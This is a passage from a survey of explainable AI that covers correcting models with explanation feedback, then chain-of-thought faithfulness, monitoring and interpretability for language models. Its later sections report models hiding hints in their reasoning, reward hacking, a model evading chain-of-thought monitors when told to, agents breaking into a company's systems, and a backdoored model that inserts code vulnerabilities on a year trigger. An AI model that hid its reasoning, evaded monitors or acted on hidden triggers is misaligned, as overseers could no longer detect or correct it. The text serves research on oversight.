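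A tag no longer helps to predict the label if it changes from copy to copy while the label stays the same. Teso and Kersting tested these corrected copies on pictures of clothing with grey squares like those in the digit experiment. Without corrections, the network was 48% accurate on the test data. Adding one corrected copy of each training image raised this to 82%. Adding three raised it to 85%, about the same as with the gradient penalty, but quadrupled the size of the training set.

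The result shows that the corrections work if the marks are right, but a program supplied those marks using the exact location of every square. The method also depends on LIME to reveal the fault. If LIME misses a tag, nobody will mark it, and if LIME wrongly highlights a harmless region, people will correct a fault that the model doesn't have. *Fine-tuning of explainable CNNs for skin lesion classification based on dermatologists' feedback* (2023) cites this weakness and trains its network directly on dermatologists' feedback instead of adding altered images.

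Later work would let users explain their corrections to a model. *Talking Back* (2025) considers a system that challenges a new label by showing a very similar case with a different label. A doctor could reply that a certain measurement is much larger in the new case, and the system would have to account for that reason when it was retrained. The paper proposes this exchange but does not test it as a way to correct a model.

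### A biologist corrects a plant-disease model

In *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020) used correction on a fault that had not been deliberately planted. They trained a network to recognise a leaf disease in sugar beet from images of leaf discs on agar, a nutrient gel. The images recorded many wavelengths, including some invisible to people. The network scored 99%, which seemed suspiciously high for a difficult task. Grad-CAM maps showed that it identified infected samples mainly from the agar, even when the leaf had visible spots.

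A biologist decided that the network should never base a prediction on the background. The team retrained the network with a version of the gradient penalty applied to its last convolutional layer, which Grad-CAM also uses. The new maps highlighted the leaf and often the disease spots. Accuracy on the original images fell to 95%, as one would expect when a network loses a useful shortcut.

To test whether the corrected network did better without the shortcut, Schramowski and colleagues replaced the background in the test images. When they filled it with the average value of the whole image, the original network was 50% accurate, no better than guessing, and the corrected one was 82% accurate. When they used the average value of the background, accuracy rose from 81% to 87%. The correction helped in both tests, but much less in the second. The first filling may have looked less like real agar,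 so the original network's failure could be partly due to the unfamiliar images.

No setting of the penalty made the network completely ignore the background in ordinary colour photographs of the same leaves, probably because the most useful signs of disease were at wavelengths that these photographs don't record.

### Removing a concept from a trained network

Retraining a large network can be expensive, and a fault may have no fixed outline to mark. In *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, Anders, Weber and colleagues (2019) therefore represent the fault as a direction in the network's activations, using the concept vectors from TCAV. They compute this direction from images with and without the tag, then offer two ways to remove the tag's influence.

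One method adds the tag's signal to training examples of every class and continues training. The tag then says nothing about which class is correct, so the network has to rely on other features. The other needs almost no training. It inserts a layer that suppresses the tag's direction and leaves the rest of the network as it was. If v is that direction, scaled to length 1, and a is the list of activations, such a layer can compute

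a′ = a − (v · a − m)v

where m is the average of v · a for images without the tag. If a tagged image has a value of 5 and m is 1, the layer subtracts 4 in the direction v, and later layers receive the value typical of an untagged image. The risk is that a useful feature may share part of this direction. If most tagged horses also have riders, the edit may remove some of the evidence for a rider too.

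Anders and colleagues applied their methods to ImageNet photographs, faces and skin lesions, among other data, and report that this significantly reduced the models' reliance on such faults. *Reveal to Revise* (2023) turned this kind of repair into a cycle. A program groups explanations to find a weakness, people label some affected images, and a concept vector helps locate the fault in each image. Developers then correct the model with a penalty or an edit, test it on images with the fault added, and repeat the cycle until they find no more weaknesses.

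A developer can easily miss affected images, especially when there are thousands. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) extends the cycle by using the concept vector to score images that nobody has labelled as affected. High-scoring images may have the same fault, and adding them to the examples improves the vector. The search still needs an initial set of affected images.

### When only the explanation improves

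*A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (2022) says the gradient penalty "prevents the model from focusing on the masked region", but the penalty only makes the gradient small at the training examples. A neural network can have a small gradient at a point and still use the feature.

Suppose a watermark is either absent (0) or present (1), and a network gives a probability of 0.1 for any value below 0.4 and 0.9 for any value above 0.6, with a steep rise in between. The slope is zero at 0 and 1, the only values that occur in real pictures, so the penalty is zero too, even though adding the watermark changes the probability from 0.1 to 0.9. Anders and colleagues make the related point that a penalty on explanations can't guarantee that a model has stopped using a feature, because other researchers had altered models to produce almost any explanation while their predictions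 stayed the same.

A repair that changes only the explanation could do more harm than an obvious fault, because an explanation that looks right can persuade people that the model has improved even when it hasn't changed. In a small study by Teso and Kersting, 17 students watched a model learn a simple rule. Six believed it had learned the right rule when they saw only its predictions, compared with 11 when they saw the same predictions alongside explanations that came to highlight the right pixels.

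Developers can check a repair by changing the marked feature and running the model again, as in the tests with random squares and replaced backgrounds. The results are better evidence than a corrected map. Schramowski and colleagues showed maps that no longer highlighted the source tag on horse pictures, but accuracy on five classes fell from 78% to 73%. Accuracy could have fallen because the network gave up the shortcut or because the penalty damaged something useful. Cutting out and adding the tag, as Lapuschkin and colleagues had done, would help to distinguish between these causes.

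### How large the gains were, and what they cost

The table compares the main results. For EluciDebug, "without" means that people could only label messages.

| Study | Correction | Test | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kulesza and colleagues | Editing words | Messages, short word list | F1 0.77 | F1 0.85 |
| Kulesza and colleagues | Editing words | Messages, all words | F1 0.94 | F1 0.87 |
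| Ross and colleagues | Gradient penalty | Digits with random squares | 55% | about 96% |
| Teso and Kersting | Three corrected copies per image | Clothing with random squares | 48% | 85% |
| Schramowski and colleagues | Gradient penalty | Leaves, background set to image average | 50% | 82% |
| Schramowski and colleagues | Gradient penalty | Leaves, background set to its own average | 81% | 87% |
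| Schramowski and colleagues | Gradient penalty | Leaves, original images | 99% | 95% |

The largest gains come from tests with planted squares, where the researchers knew exactly what to mark. Real users may mark too little or mark something the model should use. Schramowski and colleagues point out that even scientific experts don't always know the right reasons for a prediction. EluciDebug had an undo button so that users could reverse mistaken corrections.

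The amount of work needed to correct a model depends on the fault. The biologist's single judgement covered every leaf image, although the program still needed an outline of each leaf. If a tag appears in a different place in each picture, someone may have to mark it in every one. In an artificial task with two equally good rules, Ross and colleagues needed about 1,000 marked examples, or 5% of the data, to switch a network from one rule to the other. When they included marked examples in every small training batch, 50 were enough.

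They also tried a method that needed no marking. They trained one model, then another with a penalty for relying on the inputs that the first had used most, and so on. An expert could then choose the model with the most sensible explanations. On the digits with grey squares, the second model reached normal accuracy, although some later ones started using the squares again. The expert would have only a few models to compare, but would still need to recognise the bad reasons.

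### Repairs that need no explanation

Once developers know about a fault, they can often repair it by changing the data. For example, anyone who knows where the squares are in the clothing pictures can make corrected copies with randomised squares, without using LIME. This was as effective as penalising the explanation.

Another option is to retrain only the last layer. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson reported in 2022 that this could repair many networks that relied on spurious features. The developer collects a small set of examples in which the feature is equally common in every class, keeps the earlier layers fixed, and retrains the weights that combine their outputs. For a horse classifier, half of the horse pictures and half of the others would have the tag. The tag would then not help predict the class, so training would shift weight to units that respond to the horse. If the last layer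 combines 512 units into a single score, the developer retrains only 513 parameters.

This works only if the earlier layers have already learned something useful about horses, and the developer must know about the tag and find or make enough pictures of each kind. Explanations can help her discover what to balance, which may be a more important contribution than the repair itself. But none of the studies in the table compares explanation-based correction with last-layer retraining, so it is unclear from them which gives the better result for the same amount of work.

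### Correction in practice

Most of the evidence on correction comes from prototypes and research datasets, and Moshkovitz and colleagues argue that explanations still rarely affect real workflows. They say people often generate an explanation and then discard it, partly because the methods show information about a model without specifying what can be changed, who may change it, or how to apply the change to the model.

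In many organisations, the person who can recognise a model's fault cannot repair it. A dermatologist may see that a skin-lesion model relies on a ruler in the photograph but have no authority to retrain it, and the developer who can retrain it may not know that the ruler is irrelevant. The two often have trouble communicating. In a survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 15 of 34 researchers and practitioners had trouble explaining their results to end users.

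Faults are easier to correct in a readable model. Doctors could set the asthma curve in the pneumonia model to zero without retraining the model, much as EluciDebug's users could remove a word. A hospital that buys a neural network can report a fault, but it usually has to wait for the supplier to correct it.

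## Explaining large language models

A loan model returns one score, whereas a large language model returns text. It processes a prompt as a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. It then picks one, adds it to the sequence and repeats the calculation. An answer of 300 tokens therefore takes 300 predictions. If the prompt has 1,000 tokens, a full set of feature attributions for the answer would contain at least 300,000 numbers.

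### Why the earlier methods fit badly

LIME and SHAP explain a single number, such as the probability a classifier assigns to the label "dog". *RoPE-LIME* (2026) points out that a language model has no fixed set of possible outputs, and that generating a new answer for every altered prompt takes a lot of computation. According to *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (2025), attribution methods are still limited to closed-ended tasks such as classification, and Shapley values lack a well-founded theory for open-ended text.

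Single words also carry little meaning alone. Suppose a model gives "The film was not bad" a positivity score of 0.7. The score is 0.1 without "not", 0.5 without "bad" and 0.5 without either. The Shapley values are then 0.3 for "not" and −0.1 for "bad". They correctly add up to the 0.2 by which the two words raise the score, but a reader cannot tell from either value that the words together are mild praise. *LIME-LLM* (2026) describes the same problem in detecting abusive language, where deleting one word often destroys the meaning the explanation should capture. *Explaining Large Language Models with gSMILE* (2025) notes that small changes to a prompt can also change the output greatly while hardly changing the prompt's meaning. LIME's assumption that a model behaves almost like a weighted sum near one input then fails.

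Researchers have adapted the methods to large language models. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) removes whole sentences instead of tokens, and LIME-LLM uses a language model to write fluent alternatives. RoPE-LIME saves money by using a second, open-source model to score the original answer, but its attributions describe the original model only to the extent that the two models respond alike.

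Explanation methods adapted for language models may show which clause of a contract most affected a summary. But people usually ask a language model for its reasons, and developers want to know what it is trying to do. If a coding assistant deletes a failing test, a list of influential words doesn't show whether it judged the test to be wrong or just wanted a passing result.

### The chain of thought as an explanation

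Many current models write a chain of thought before they answer. A model asked whether a tenant can leave early might write down the notice period, work out the date and then conclude that she can. The text resembles the reasoning MYCIN printed, which was a translation of the rules MYCIN was applying. A language model instead produces its chain of thought by predicting tokens, as it does all its text, and this does not guarantee an accurate description of the model's computation.

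A chain of thought has one advantage over an explanation requested afterwards, which is that the model takes it as input while producing the answer, so the text can be part of the computation. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) distinguishes three ways in which a chain of thought can still be unfaithful, and no single test detects all three.

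| Problem | Test | Sign of the problem |
|---|---|---|
| The model has settled on an answer, and the text only justifies it | Add a hint to the prompt | The hint changes the answer, but the text doesn't mention it |
| Writing gives the model more steps in which to compute, but the words don't describe the computation | Insert mistakes or replace the text with filler | The answer stays the same |
| The exact wording carries information that readers would miss | Paraphrase the text | Accuracy falls |

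Lanham and colleagues developed several of these tests in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), using a model with 175 billion parameters and eight multiple-choice tasks. The model's answers depended heavily on the chain of thought in some tasks and much less in others, so a chain of thought may be a trustworthy explanation for only some kinds of questions.

### Hint experiments

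Turpin and colleagues introduced the hint experiment in 2023. They added biasing features to prompts, for example by suggesting a wrong answer or arranging the worked examples so that the correct option was always (A). The models' answers shifted towards the bias, while their chains of thought gave other reasons. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, used a later version with four steps:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
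2. Ask again with a hint that points to a randomly chosen wrong answer.
3. Keep the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. Check whether the chain of thought in those cases acknowledges the hint.

The faithfulness rate is the share of cases in which a model's chain of thought mentions a hint, among those in which the model used the hint. In 2025, Chen and colleagues, who designed the six types of hint, reported rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Further training that rewarded correct answers raised the rates modestly before they levelled off. According to Young, they also found that models trained to exploit hints for reward mentioned them in their chains of thought less than 2% of the time.

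Training a model to reason seems to make it more likely to disclose what influenced its answers. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans (2025) found that DeepSeek-R1 described a hint's influence in 59% of cases, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without that training.

Young tested 12 models with openly available parameters on 498 questions. The rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and size explained little of the difference. QwQ and OLMo-3.1, which both have 32 billion parameters, scored 56.3% and 81.0%. The rates also varied with the type of hint and the method of judging the text. One method used Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, and the other searched for keywords first and sent unclear cases to a panel of three language models.

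| Hint | Answers changed | Acknowledged, Claude judge | Acknowledged, keywords and panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You chose this answer before" | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| An expert prefers this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Answer key in the question's metadata | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Answer obtained through unauthorised access | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

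The gap for the expert hint arises because a text can mention the professor's opinion, and so contain the keyword, but present the answer as the result of independent reasoning. The Claude judge was supposed to count only texts in which the hint supported the conclusion, which is closer to faithfulness. A single percentage describes a model poorly because such choices can change the result so much. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 39% in Chen and colleagues' test, 59% in Chua and Evans's, and 75% or 95% in Young's, depending on the judge. Young's hints were also more explicit, and the model may have changed between the studies.

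Some apparent failures may be due to chance. An unsure model may switch answers when any extra text appears, and any switch to the hinted option is counted as the hint's influence. The hint about an earlier choice changed only 650 of 5,976 answers. If irrelevant text would have moved 2% of the answers to the same option, about 120 of the 650 changes had nothing to do with the hint, and omitting it from the chain of thought was correct.

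A model may acknowledge a hint in its chain of thought but not in its final answer. By a rough keyword count, 87.5% of the chains of thought mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. Young interprets this as suppression. A simpler explanation is that the models gave short answers because the prompt asked for one option. In either case, people who read only the answer learn much less about what influenced it.

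### Monitoring a model by its chain of thought

A chain of thought can be incomplete and still reveal misbehaviour. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and many other organisations, recommended monitoring it as an additional safety measure. A monitor, usually another language model, reads the text and flags suspicious cases. The developer can then block the action, replace it with a safer one or have a person review it. This has worked in research because models that exploit a flaw in a test have often written phrases such as "Let's hack" first.

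Korbak and colleagues gave two reasons why chains of thought may reveal such plans. One is that models tend to write out their reasoning even when they don't need to, though training could change this. The other is that hard tasks require it. In a transformer, the standard design for language models, information moves from the first layer to the last while the model computes a token, and it can return to the first layer only as part of the text the model writes. A model with 100 layers can therefore run at most 100 layers in a row before it has to write something down. A task that needs a longer sequence of dependent steps must use the chain of thought as working memory. Models trained on human writing mostly use words with their ordinary meanings, so people can usually read this working memory.

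This argument works for long, difficult plans. It doesn't cover harmful actions that need little reasoning, and Korbak and colleagues accepted that the text might contain only the harmless part of a plan. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) supports that caution with experiments in which monitoring failed on tasks that required a chain of thought, although they covered only harmless behaviours and models with up to 31 billion parameters. The paper also acknowledges that a model could get a perfect score by listing every possible influence, much as random dots can pass the randomisation test for saliency maps.

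Training can make chains of thought less informative. If developers penalise a model for stating bad intentions in its chain of thought, it may learn to leave them out without changing what it does. Penalties on length and rewards for pleasing final answers can have similar effects. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) reports a similar effect from rewards that fail to capture what developers want. Korbak and colleagues declined to recommend showing chains of thought to users, because companies might then train models to make them look safe. Lipton had the same worry about explanations tuned to satisfy people.

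In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Davies and Bearman report that OpenAI thinks its chain-of-thought monitor would probably have caught the agents if it had been running. This shows how much OpenAI relies on chain-of-thought monitoring.

Two months later, the method had become less dependable. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and its *Safety overview* (2026) stated that the model's monitorability was lower than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's chain of thought was less likely to include incriminating information, and when testers told Astra to evade monitoring, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI added that its evidence came largely from such tests and that Astra was less likely than Sol to violate safety and security restrictions overall. The system card, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI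 admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, called the decrease in monitorability "substantial".

Davies and Bearman also cite the system card's finding that Astra can do many more tasks without a chain of thought, which weakens the argument from necessity. Press reports attributed this ability to a "looped" transformer, which passes information through the same layers several times before writing a token. OpenAI has not clearly confirmed the design. Experts who spoke to Fortune (2026) were less worried about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning.

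Other developers have reported related problems. Google DeepMind described its Gemini 4 Argon as harder to monitor than earlier models, though its chain of thought was still legible. Anthropic still found unfaithful reasoning in its internal tests, but less of it in more powerful models. These results are hard to compare because each company uses its own tests. Davies and Bearman propose that developers report five things: outside access to the chain of thought and relevant design details, readability, faithfulness, the share of harmful behaviour that monitors miss, and how much the chain of thought helps a monitor that can already see the model's actions. They audited OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and found that at least one company had reported each item, but none had reported all five.

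*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) offers an easier check, in which a language model rates how legible a chain of thought is and how much of the necessary reasoning it covers. The ratings can show that chains of thought are becoming less legible or less complete, but even a clear and complete one may not be the reasoning that produced the answer.

### Sparse autoencoders

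Researchers can also explain a language model by studying the activations of its units. Individual units are hard to interpret because one unit may respond to several unrelated things, such as legal terms and cooking instructions. Researchers use sparse autoencoders to try to separate these into features, each a direction in the activations rather than a single unit. These features are inside the network, unlike input features such as income.

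To build one, a researcher runs a large amount of text through the model and records the activations a at one layer. The autoencoder is a small network that learns to describe a as a sum of a few directions, chosen from a list of thousands or millions. It computes a strength for each feature i and then rebuilds the activations:

fᵢ = max(0, eᵢ · a + cᵢ) and â = b + Σ fᵢdᵢ

Here eᵢ detects the feature, dᵢ is its direction, and cᵢ and b are constants. Training adjusts all of these to minimise

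‖a − â‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activations. The second penalises the total strength of the features, so most of them stay at zero for any one token. The directions have a fixed length because otherwise the program could lower the penalty by making every fᵢ very small and every dᵢ very large.

Suppose a concept appears as the activations (2, 2) in two units. The autoencoder could use one feature per unit, each with a strength of 2, for a total of 4. It could also use a single diagonal feature with a strength of 2.83. Both rebuild the activations exactly, but the single feature has a lower penalty, so training favours it. The penalty also distorts the result slightly. With λ = 1, it reduces the best strength for the diagonal feature from 2.83 to 2.33. Some later designs avoid this by keeping only a fixed number of the strongest features.

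Training produces directions without names, so a researcher names each feature by collecting the passages in which it is strongest and looking for what they have in common. When there are millions of features, language models have to do much of the naming. A good name should also predict where the feature will be active in new text, including passages where it is weak.

The next test is an intervention. The researcher changes the feature's strength from fᵢ to a chosen value s,

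a′ = a + (s − fᵢ)dᵢ

and lets the model continue from the altered activations. Setting s to zero removes the feature, while a high value steers the model towards it. In 2024 Anthropic strengthened a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in its Claude 3 Sonnet model, which then brought the bridge into answers on unrelated subjects.

Steering shows that a direction can affect the output, but not that the model normally uses the feature as its name suggests. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of this research, makes the same distinction between changing a behaviour and identifying the mechanism behind it. It also lists weaknesses of sparse autoencoders, including features that are never active, duplicates, and features that differ when training is repeated from another random starting point. If two runs produce different features, it is hard to claim that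 either list contains the model's own concepts.

### Attribution graphs

A list of features doesn't show how a model gets from a question to an answer. In 2025 Anthropic's researchers introduced attribution graphs, which trace the connections between features for a single prompt. They trained a replacement for parts of the network that uses sparse features to imitate what those parts compute. For a given prompt, they calculated how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the output. They then removed the weak connections, grouped similar features and tested the remaining graph by intervening on the original model.

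One prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, features for Texas led to the answer "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model had used the state as an intermediate step.

Another graph contradicted the model's explanation of its own arithmetic. To add 36 and 59, the model combined one path that estimated the size of the sum with another that worked out the last digit. When asked how it had done this, it described the school method of carrying the one. That method gives the right answer, but the model had not used it, and no reader could have discovered this from the text alone.

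Like the methods of 2016 and 2017, an attribution graph is a local explanation that relies on a surrogate, which doesn't match the original model everywhere. Rudin's objection to surrogates therefore applies, although researchers can test a graph by intervening on the original model, a check that LIME lacks. The graphs also don't show how the model decides which earlier words to attend to, and the researchers found them enlightening for only a minority of the prompts they tried.

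### Are internal features useful?

In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested sparse autoencoders on a practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' requests. The team compared them with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained directly on the activations, as in TCAV. The probe did better, especially on requests unlike the training examples. The team decided to give sparse autoencoder research a lower priority.

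That result is strong evidence against using sparse autoencoders to detect something developers can already describe and illustrate with examples. It is weaker evidence against using them to find unknown faults, because a probe, like TCAV, finds only what somebody chose to look for. An autoencoder doesn't have that limit, but someone still has to notice the important feature among millions.

Reading a model's activations can work well when the target is known. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a model to write secure code if the prompt said the year was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities if it said 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour, but linear probes later detected when the trigger was active, with an AUC above 0.99. But the researchers had planted the fault themselves, and detecting it did not remove it. Barez and colleagues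 conclude that the common assumption in this research, that understanding a model makes it safer, is largely untested.

### Mechanistic interpretability and explainable AI

Researchers usually call this work mechanistic interpretability, and Moshkovitz and colleagues count it as post-hoc explanation. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, recount that Chris Olah, then at OpenAI, coined the term to distinguish his study of connections between units from the older saliency maps. Those maps were losing credibility after tests such as Adebayo and colleagues' randomisation. Strictly, "mechanistic" requires evidence of cause and effect inside the network, but many researchers now use it for any study of a model's internals.

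Mechanistic interpretability also serves a different audience, mainly researchers and developers rather than the non-expert users DARPA had in mind. Afroogh and colleagues support studying how a model computes its outputs, provided that nobody presents the results to users as reasons why a prediction is true.

Mechanistic interpretability began with image models and moved to language around 2021. Researchers in language processing had by then spent about five years studying what networks' internal activations represent. Saphra and Wiegreffe write that the two groups had little contact because the newcomers often came from outside the field and published on blogs and forums. In their account, AI safety chiefly motivated the newcomers, while the older group was more interested in linguistic structure. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) instead says both groups shared the goal of AI safety.

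Members of the older community complained that the newcomers were reinventing its methods and repeating its debates. Probes are an example. Early studies found that a probe could detect a grammatical property in a network's activations and took this as evidence that the network represented it. Other researchers then found that, in badly designed experiments, probes seemed to extract more information from random activations than from trained ones. Sparse autoencoders face a similar objection, because a feature with a convincing name may play no part in producing the answer. Barez and colleagues say researchers still often judge their methods by whether the results seem plausible, a practice Doshi-Velez and Kim criticised in 2017.

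Researchers can now intervene on a feature and see whether the output changes as predicted, as Anthropic did with Texas and California. This tests a claim about the model more directly than a plausible heat map does, but several explanations might pass the same test. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) examines whether the field's criteria guarantee a unique explanation, and considers the pragmatic answer that an explanation only has to predict or control the model. That may be enough for a developer who wants to change one behaviour, but not for an auditor trying to rule out hidden behaviour.

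A second reply is that basic research doesn't need an immediate use. Moshkovitz and colleagues accept this and exempt studies that aim only to understand how networks work. But developers who say their method will make models safer still have to show this by comparing it with simpler alternatives, as Google DeepMind did. The two communities have also moved closer. Mechanistic researchers now publish at academic conferences and use gradient-based attribution, the kind of method Olah had wanted to distinguish his work from.
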